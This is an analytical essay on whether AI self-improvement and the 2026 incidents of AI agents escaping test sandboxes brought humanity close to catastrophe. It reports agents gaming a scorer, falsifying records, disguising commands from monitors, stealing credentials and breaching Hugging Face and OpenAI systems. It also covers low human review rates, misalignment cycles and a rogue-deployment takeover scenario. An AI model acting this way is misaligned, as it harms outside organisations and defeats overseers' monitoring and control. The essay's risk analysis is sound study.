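Here c is a constant, λ measures how much faster research goes when a company adds researchers, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Growth gets faster as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and fades if λ is smaller. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of A then makes growth about 1.31 times as fast (2 to the power 0.39), and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

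The paper also estimates the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million full-time researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

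Having 20 million researchers does not in itself give anyone the ability to overpower a government. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A state with a modest military lead might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, for example in cyberspace. An AI system pursuing its own aims could presumably use the same advantage.

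The calculation could be wrong for several reasons. In two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent range for λ/β extends below 1, where progress fades. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and data may run short in fields such as biology, where a system cannot check its own answers quickly. Even if software improved rapidly, laboratory experiments and the supply of specialised materials would still delay new technologies. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration would probably be narrow, with breakthroughs in mathematics and programming but slow progress in messier subjects.

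But a narrow acceleration could still be dangerous if the wrong things speed up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) predicts that self-improvement will speed up AI development more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time.

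All this makes premise 2 plausible for systems that might exist after a long run of self-sustaining acceleration, but much less plausible for the systems companies had in 2026. In a May report quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start "small rogue deployments". That is worrying, but far short of defeating a government. The calculation by Chan and colleagues also starts when AI has taken over all the research, which has not happened, and covers more than a year from that point. People might miss the danger or fail to agree on a response during that time, but they would have many chances to intervene.

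### Would the systems have been misaligned?

No company knows how to train a system that reliably does what its developers intend. Pachocki has written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model, Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests did not distinguish it from the company's ordinary models. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and may then behave differently.

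Self-improvement could make this worse through what Pistillo and colleagues call a misalignment cycle. A misaligned AI system that helps build its successor could corrupt the training data or sabotage the tests that would have exposed the problem. The successor would then be misaligned too, and more capable. After several rounds, people might be dealing with a powerful system whose aims nobody chose.

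However, these facts show only that developers cannot prove their systems safe. The systems may still be safe, just as an old bridge may be sound without an inspection certificate. Misalignment also comes in degrees. An agent that breaks into a company's servers to pass a test, as the July agents did, is misaligned, but this doesn't mean it would try to take over the world.

The usual reply is Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. By this reasoning, a system whose only goal is high marks might seize the computer that awards them and disable anyone who could switch it off. But a system would act this way only if it could plan that far ahead and expected to succeed. For a weaker system, ordinary cheating is easier. AI might also speed up safety research, making later systems better aligned than earlier ones. It seems likely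 that a self-improving AI built with the methods of 2026 would have been misaligned to some extent, but much less certain that it would have tried to take power from people.

### A sceptic's evidence, one year on

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi disputed the first three premises together. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. He argued that both works depend on the same sequence, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. He looked for each step in the record from 2023 to 2025 and found no example of any. He also argued that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and the growing power of a few technology companies, which could be true whether or not AI is dangerous in other ways.

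His main factual claim was that no system had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. A year later this still appears to be true. Cunningham and Chan are much more worried than he was, but both agree in their papers that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

He also wrote that people had made every major breakthrough in AI model design, and that no leading model had ever proposed and tested a new kind of architecture. There is still no clear counterexample, but people now contribute less than he described. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people did little except set the direction. Chan and colleagues mention a case in which AI systems working alone found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had.

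El Louadi's claim that progress showed no bend upwards was already doubtful when he made it. METR tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. According to Chan and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months at first, but about every three months since 2024. The bend doesn't prove that AI was improving itself, because companies were also spending more and using new training methods.

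His evidence of diminishing returns was that annual gains on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion. This argument is weak because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models get close to full marks.

Later events have weakened his claims about misalignment the most. He listed the misalignment of superintelligent systems as "none observed", which remains literally true because no such system exists. But he also described strategic misalignment in general as persistently absent, and claimed that rates of catastrophic failure were falling by orders of magnitude every year. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers without instructions to do so. Pistillo and colleagues class the incidents as the first real "bounded"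 losses of control, meaning that they could have done great damage but people could contain them.

El Louadi admitted that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration, but he still thought that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. It should make them only slightly more sceptical, because for most of that time no computer could do any useful AI research, so those years are weak evidence about what happens once computers can.

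### Extinction or permanent loss of control?

An AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people who run its power stations and make its chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will need people for this work. Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the July attack. Lee is a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years.

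Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with mines, factories and robots, could keep expanding their own population if every human died. She thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient to wipe out humanity completely, and that it will more likely than not become so within ten years. Lee puts the chance of AI becoming self-sufficient within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

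Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year. She suspects that these robots aren't very useful because they have bad brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way behind. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when cut, while a robot might need a new elbow motor every week. Six years earlier, he visited a firm whose delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, seemed about to appear everywhere. The firm has grown since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

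Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. She can also imagine superintelligent systems doing without humanoid robots, by directing laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

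Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. For a claim about 2026, this agreement matters more than their forecasts, because any AI system that wiped out humanity that year would soon have stopped working.

This doesn't make extinction impossible. A system might not care about its own survival, or might not understand how much it depended on people. It could also help someone release a virus that killed more people than either of them expected. But the five premises describe a different case, in which a system becomes more intelligent than people and uses its intelligence to get what it wants. A system like that would probably keep people alive for as long as it needed them.

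Permanent loss of control is easier to imagine. Lee accepts that an AI model could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes they would refuse. Because people could refuse, Cotra thinks it matters how many the AI would need. If it needed only a few hundred, it might find enough who were willing or could be threatened. Tens of millions would be much harder to control, and many of them could turn off the electricity.

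The loss of control would also have to be permanent. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable agents might set themselves up outside their developers' computers, in networks that people would struggle to contain. Removing them could be slow and expensive, but if people could eventually do it, the loss of control would not be permanent.

### Was the protection fragile?

The best evidence for premise 5 is that people read very little of what AI does. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts of AI activity as possibly harmful. That is roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that people look at about one transcript in a million, or fewer. If an agent learned how to avoid the monitors, a human reviewer would be very unlikely to catch it by chance.

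Companies also have reasons to reduce human involvement further. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without that wait, the work would take about a fifth of the time, so a company that insists on human approval may fall behind one that doesn't. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September Pachocki called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Safety is fragile if it depends on fierce competitors agreeing to slow down.

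However, people still made the most consequential decisions in 2026, such as whether to release a model. Human review was only one of the barriers, and probably not the most important. AI systems lacked the ability to defeat a government, and they needed tens of millions of people to keep them running. A lapse in review, such as an engineer forgetting to check a log in July, could not have removed either of these barriers, because it would not have given the agents military power or the ability to run a chip factory.

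A defender might answer that the systems were improving too quickly for such barriers to last. This may well be right, but it changes the meaning of "close" from how nearly a disaster happened to how soon one could happen. A toddler who can't yet reach the stove is safe from it today, however fast he is growing. His parents should move the pans before next year, but he did not nearly burn himself this morning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent, according to The Korea Times. He could be right even if the risk in 2026 was close to zero.

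### Multiplying the premises

Suppose that someone gives premise 1 a probability of 0.8, and each later premise 0.8 conditional on all those before it. The probability that all five are true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If she gives each premise 0.5 instead, the result is about 0.03. So a person can find each premise convincing and still have to conclude that they are probably not all true.

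Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which covered the period up to 2070. He gave a 65 per cent chance that advanced AI systems capable of planning and strategy would be feasible to build, an 80 per cent chance that people would have strong incentives to build them, and a 40 per cent chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones. He then gave a 65 per cent chance that some systems would seek power in damaging ways, a 40 per cent chance that this would permanently disempower humanity, and a 95 per cent chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these figures gives about 5 per cent. A year later he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

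Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the 0.33 above measure different things. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a series of events to get the probability of a catastrophe. The near-miss argument ends with a judgement that the protection was fragile, so multiplying the probabilities of its premises gives the probability that a catastrophe was close. If "close" means a one-in-ten risk, someone who arrives at 0.33 thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that humanity ran a one-in-ten risk.

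A common complaint about this method is that it tends to produce probabilities that are too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He assumed an even chance at each, which gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won, and although a single result can't refute a 2 per cent forecast, the reasoning was weak, because a candidate who had survived the first five stages would have been in a much stronger position than Trump was in August. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People think they are estimating each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, but they keep picturing the world as it is now. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who divides an argument into enough steps can make its conclusion look unlikely.

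The same danger applies to the five premises. The probability of premise 4 should be estimated assuming that premises 2 and 3 are true, and therefore that a misaligned system can overpower governments. Someone who gives premise 4 a probability of 0.5 because extinction seems hard to believe may be overlooking that assumption, and 0.5 may be too low. A sensible check is to estimate the probability of the conclusion directly as well and, if the two answers are far apart, to find out which step is responsible.

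The other complaint is that there may be several routes to disaster. As *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) notes, several writers think that people often misread arguments about AI risk as a single story in which every step must happen. Some of these writers prefer a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show the different combinations of failures that could cause the same accident. Suppose that there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3 per cent chance. The chance of at least one is:

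1 − 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.087

That is almost three times the risk from any one route. But real routes are unlikely to be independent, since poor monitoring, for example, would make several of them more likely at once. If they tend to happen together, the overall risk is lower than calculated here.

Other routes also may not support the claim about self-improving AI. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI agents inside companies could cause a loss of control without an intelligence explosion. If this could have happened in 2026, AI may have been more dangerous than the five premises suggest, but not because of self-improvement.

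### Danger without constraints

Suppose that catastrophe would have had a 30 per cent chance if nothing had constrained AI, and that the chance of there being no constraints was 5 per cent. Then the risk from this route was:

0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

That is 1.5 per cent, so anyone who quotes the 30 per cent alone overstates the risk by a factor of 20.

Premise 5 is about the strength of the constraints, but "fragile" is too vague to translate into a number. If the chance of no constraints was 50 per cent instead of 5, the risk from this route would be 15 per cent, and most people would probably agree that catastrophe was close. So two people could agree about how dangerous unconstrained AI would be and still disagree about whether there was a near miss. Most writing about AI risk concerns that danger, and much less concerns how likely the constraints were to fail.

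It is also unclear which constraints the defender imagines removing. If they are only the safeguards that companies put on their systems, the systems would have been no more capable than they really were, and a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe looks far too high. OpenAI had already reduced some of the safeguards before the July attack, and the result was a serious break-in but nowhere near a takeover. If "unconstrained" means that AI goes on improving itself for years while nobody intervenes, 30 per cent is easier to defend. But then the chance of there being no constraints has to include the chance that AI would have reached that stage in the period in question, and for 2026 even 5 per cent looks high. A defender who takes the 30 per cent from an imagined future and the 5 per cent from the state of the safeguards in 2026 is multiplying probabilities from two different situations.

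## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate for the incident version of the claim, and the best documented. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on it. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, published their own report the same day, after spending six days in OpenAI's offices. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

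### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI runs the test to find out how much its models could do if misused, so it switches off the filters that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks.

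According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be sealed off from everything else. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal server that was connected to the internet.

Some of the tasks are impossible because the known flaw gives an attacker no way in. Before July, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to think than its customers' agents get, and the agents with more time rarely gave up.

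About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent and to work in groups, and had sometimes accidentally rewarded it for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward.

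### Two months of early signs

On 8 May an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through the software server, because its spreadsheet task depended on files it could not open. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server to ask whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had got onto the internet. At about that time a team inside OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access, but the managers who later handled the problem did not know what the notes meant.

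On 26 June agents made themselves administrators of the server, and a security alert followed the next day. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI then opened a security investigation, blocked the flaws it had found and rebuilt the server, which wiped the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were on the internet again.

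Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In its August post on the incident, OpenAI accepted that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### The attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the main message board to a single agent. Late on 8 July, the agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board, though all of them were supposed to be working alone.

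Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have scored full marks by submitting it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they spent several days trying to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents tried to swap their target software for an easier version, and others looked for ways to falsify their own records. Many of the experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them, so coordinators recruited agents that had little time left. Several volunteers crashed their own runs to gather information for the others.

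Hugging Face became a target because it hosts datasets from tests like this one. The agents hoped that records of earlier runs would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled about 60 as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but interest in the scorer seems the better explanation, since many of the agents already had their flags and were confident that no honest solution existed.

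On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left on the public web. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data, and that afternoon another ran its own commands on the company's machines. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90 per cent of those already established on the board. In less than 13 hours they went from one compromised program to administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

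Many agents noted in their reasoning that none of this was part of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few refused to take part. Another agent had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's running machines. It decided not to use the key on ethical grounds, but it kept exploring with its stolen credentials.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

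### Damage and discovery

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and took full control of at least one. They copied four private collections of source code and credentials for the company's network and internal messaging system. They also took over a program that somebody else was running at Modal, a cloud computing firm, and used it as a base.

The agents did much less to Hugging Face's customers. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, which appear from their names to be connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that people download.

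Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to a freely downloadable model they could run themselves. At that point they knew that AI agents had attacked them, but not whose agents they were. They reported the crime to the police.

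On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own agents had turned to its research network. At 12:03 on 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about them, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. At 17:34 one agent solved a challenge from the test.

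On 20 July, OpenAI connected the two attacks, and it announced its involvement the next day. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July they had stopped running the experimental model altogether.

### The barriers

Between this attack and the end of human life there were at least seven barriers:

| Barrier | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the test | Failed | Agents reached the internet in May, and again in July after OpenAI had repaired the server |
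| Monitoring | Failed at OpenAI until 19 July; held at Hugging Face | OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning in these tests; Hugging Face's alarms worked |
| Human response | Failed in June; held in July | On-call staff let the June run continue; both companies later shut the agents out |
| The agents' obedience to their instructions | Failed | Most agents on the board joined the attack, and many had noted that it was outside their task |
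| The agents' lack of interest in ruling people | Held | Their aim was to pass the test |
| Their inability to survive outside OpenAI's computers | Never tested | OpenAI's timeline lists no attempt to copy a model elsewhere |
| Their inability to gain physical power | Never tested | No agent is known to have tried to control weapons, factories or power supplies |

OpenAI's failures of isolation and monitoring were probably connected. The company already used monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended them to these tests. It now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. The security team would also have had to act on the alert,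 and in June the staff on call had decided not to act on one.

The agents also damaged the evidence that monitors depend on. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while really running another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this method but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

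This is the main reason to say that the fifth barrier held. Bostrom argues that agents will gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever their goals. The July agents fit the first part of this prediction surprisingly well. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. There is much less sign that they resisted shutdown. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and one posted a notice that its login no longer worked. Coordinators also persuaded agents to wreck their own runs, which agents fighting for survival would be unlikely to do.

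But nobody at OpenAI had designed this barrier. The agents' aims stayed narrow perhaps because the test was narrow, and a different task might have given them a reason to hide from people. How they would have behaved then is unknown, and the investigators' remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Either of the two untested barriers may be weak. For physical power there is other evidence, because no amount of access to Hugging Face's servers would have ended AI's dependence on human workers. The evidence is less reassuring on whether the agents could have survived outside OpenAI. They could break into other companies' computers and run programs there, but running a large AI model takes far more computing power than running a short script, and the computers' owners would probably notice the theft. It seems conceivable that the agents could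 have hidden for a few weeks, but they would still have lacked physical power.

### "More than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a warning shot in a post giving her own view. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Many people would take this to mean that humanity had a narrow escape. One reader asked how a takeover would work and listed possibilities including superhuman nanotechnology, a robot uprising, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. The reader thought most of these would not be available to AI within six months.

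Cotra explained her reasoning on 30 August. In her scenario, agents inside an AI company first set up a "rogue deployment", running on the company's computers for their own purposes without its knowledge. They recruit newer and more capable models as the company develops them, and weaken the systems that might expose the group. Meanwhile the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls the development of future models. By then governments and armed forces may also depend on these systems, and the agents could seize power by force. Her six months apply only to the first step. She expects leading models to be capable of establishing a rogue deployment by the end of February 2027, so in early December 2026 it is too soon to say whether she was right.

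If "of the way" refers to steps along this route, 50 per cent is much too high. For a few hours on 19 July the agents had something like the beginning of a rogue deployment, but they were conspicuous and OpenAI removed them the next day. Cotra herself wrote that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky. The agents had not recruited a later generation of models or gained control of the company or an army.

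The figure of more than 50 per cent also can't be the probability that the July attack would end in takeover. A probability that high would make the attack the worst near miss in history, and Cotra does not suggest that it was. She gives no probability for that outcome.

She seems to be measuring growth in bad behaviour. She compares the July attack with earlier cheating by its scale, how much the agents cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how deceptive they were. Six months earlier, a typical case was a single agent that edited the tests it was supposed to pass. She argues that another jump of the same size might motivate agents to maintain a hidden presence inside a company.

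A high jumper who improves from 1.50 metres to 2.00 metres has come more than half of the way to the men's world record of 2.45. Doing this in six months would be impressive, but it would be little evidence of his chance of breaking the record, because the last 45 centimetres are much harder than the first 50. With AI, the rest of the gap may be as easy to close as the first part. That depends on how quickly companies improve their training and safeguards, and Cotra's comparison is not enough to determine this.

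The scale also has no units. Nobody can say how much cooperation between agents should count the same as a given amount of deception, so another investigator with the same transcripts might have written 20 per cent or 70. The scale ends at takeover, and Cotra thinks extinction would also require AI to be self-sufficient. Her figure is a serious warning about where AI behaviour is heading, from someone who had read the transcripts, but it does not estimate how close humanity came to extinction in July.

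### An ordinary security failure?

Some people have described the attack in much less dramatic terms. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out what it could do, and that it behaved somewhat cautiously. Most of its 17,600 recorded actions failed. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects material on AI security, files the episode under "accidental cyberattacks". Willison (2026) also quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, who said that one of the firm's customers had left a service open for anyone on the internet to use, and that Modal's own defences were never breached.

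On this view, the July attack resulted from familiar mistakes. Users left their credentials in public, and OpenAI gave thousands of agents the same login for a server connected to the internet. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, asks how the attack differs from the Morris Worm, a program that spread out of control after a student released it in 1988. The worm was also an experiment that escaped, and the student was prosecuted.

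Much of this is right. Sharing a password is bad security with or without superintelligence, and OpenAI accepts in its technical report that the basic rules of computer security still apply. The worm is a less helpful comparison, because it could use only the methods its author had written into it. The July agents found previously unknown flaws, and when OpenAI closed one route, they found another within about a day of the tests restarting. An equally careless company could have run the same test on 2023 models with little danger, because those models could not have done this.

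How near an event came to disaster depends on the precautions that were in place at the time. The mistakes in these incidents were ordinary, and if cheap precautions would have stopped the agents, future attacks should be easier to prevent. But that does not show that the incidents themselves were far from disaster.

Still, the security view explains well how far the attack went. The agents moved through computers using stolen credentials and software flaws. These gave them access only to certain systems and could not have given them control of the physical world.

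Schneier also writes that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company, a danger that does not depend on the agents' goals. For several days Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken into its systems but not who was running them. If international tensions had been higher, a government might have guessed who was responsible.

### "Warning shot" and the forecast of a swarm

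OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot" twice in its August post. The first time, it called the incident evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. The transcripts support each of these claims. Later, it described the incident as a warning that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. This is a claim about what models can do, and OpenAI could equally have made it if Hugging Face had caught the first agent within a minute.

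In September, Dario Amodei forecast that an AI swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He was presumably influenced by what had happened in July, but his forecast is about more capable systems, and people will be able to judge it between March and September 2027. Even if it comes true, that will not show that the July agents nearly took over the internet. Their break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack, is a fact regardless of the forecast's outcome.

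These statements therefore do not show that insiders agree there was a near miss. OpenAI, which saw a warning shot, was describing the abilities of current models; Cotra, who saw a takeover more than half complete, the growth of bad behaviour; and Amodei, who expected a swarm within a year, the abilities of future models. None of them said that the July attack had a substantial chance of becoming an unrecoverable catastrophe.

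### The other incidents

AI agents also broke into organisations other than Hugging Face in 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in September on fully simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. With its cyber filters switched off, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

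OpenAI's technical report describes a smaller episode that fits the definition of a near miss unusually well. On 9 July, agents replaced trusted software on the internal server with their own version. Any machine that requested the trusted software might have received the agents' version and run it automatically. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did.

| Case | What happened | Near miss of |
|---|---|---|
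| Hugging Face, July | About 700 agents broke in; one held a key that could delete running machines | A serious outage, or tampering with software that other people download |
| OpenAI's software server, 9 July | Agents planted their own version of trusted software, and no machine is known to have run it | Agents taking over more of OpenAI's test machines |
| OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July | Agents gained administrator control for a few hours | A longer and better hidden rogue deployment |
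| Anthropic's tests, from April | Models breached three organisations | Wider damage to outside companies; already an accident for the three |
| UK AI Security Institute, September | A model attacked simulated targets that were outside its task | Nothing, because the targets were not real; a warning shot |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 November | An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, and never ran them | A leak of private email |

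The Anthropic breaches show that the July attack was not unique to one company or one experimental model. They do not bring extinction any closer, since three break-ins of this kind could not produce an army any more than one could. They matter more for the rogue deployment, because if agents from two companies had already escaped their tests by accident, agents trying to hide would probably have found somewhere to do it.

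How close the November case came to causing harm depends on why the agent never ran its scripts. If its run ended before it got to them, only timing protected the people whose email it would have copied. If it decided that using them would be wrong, as the agent with the power to delete Hugging Face's machines had done, then the last safeguard was the agent's own judgement, and someone would need to find out how reliable that judgement is.

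## What would have happened otherwise

Without the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's agents might have kept control of its research cluster for months. The logs cannot show whether they would have, because they record only what happened after the alert. All near-miss claims have this difficulty, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise.

Historians have long argued over whether counterfactual statements are worth making. E. H. Carr dismissed them as parlour games. The usual reply, given in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015), is that nearly everyone who talks about causes already uses counterfactuals. Saying that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War implies that the war would probably not have broken out if he had lived. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) points out that Carr himself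 used a counterfactual when he wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Political scientists also test causes this way, according to *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon 1991), especially when they have only a few real cases to compare.

Carr was right that people can easily invent counterfactuals to suit themselves. Lebow gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Former Kennedy administration officials later said that Nikita Khrushchev would never have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been tougher with him. They had no evidence for this, but it became the conventional wisdom and, in Lebow's view, helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggested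 the opposite, that Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared an invasion of Cuba.

### Six tests

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for separating good counterfactuals from convenient ones, in a book they edited in 1996. In plain words, anyone who puts forward a counterfactual should:

1. say exactly what changes and exactly what follows;
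2. state the causal link between the two, and check that it contradicts neither itself nor the change;
3. alter as few known facts as possible;
4. use only links that fit well-established theories;
5. use only links that fit well-established statistics;
6. work out what else those links predict about the real world, and check whether it is true.

Counterfactuals are hard to state clearly. Levy notes that "if the assassination had failed" covers several different cases. Gavrilo Princip might have missed, or killed only the archduke's wife, or never have fired at all, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently each time. "There would have been no war" is also vague, since it could mean no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or for years afterwards. But too much detail is also a mistake, because each extra detail makes the imagined case less likely.

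In the American election of 2000, a small change, a few more valid ballots in Florida, would have made Al Gore president instead of George W. Bush. It is much harder to say whether Gore would have invaded Iraq in 2003. Levy describes a study by the political scientist Frank Harvey, who looked at Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the faulty intelligence and public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. So a change can come very close to happening even if its supposed result was never close. Popular near-miss stories tend to cover the change in detail and the result only briefly.

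Small changes also bring about others. Richard Nixon narrowly lost the 1960 election. Lebow argues that if he had won, he would probably have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to. The same hawkishness that might have led Nixon to bomb the missiles, and perhaps start a nuclear war, could therefore have prevented their deployment.

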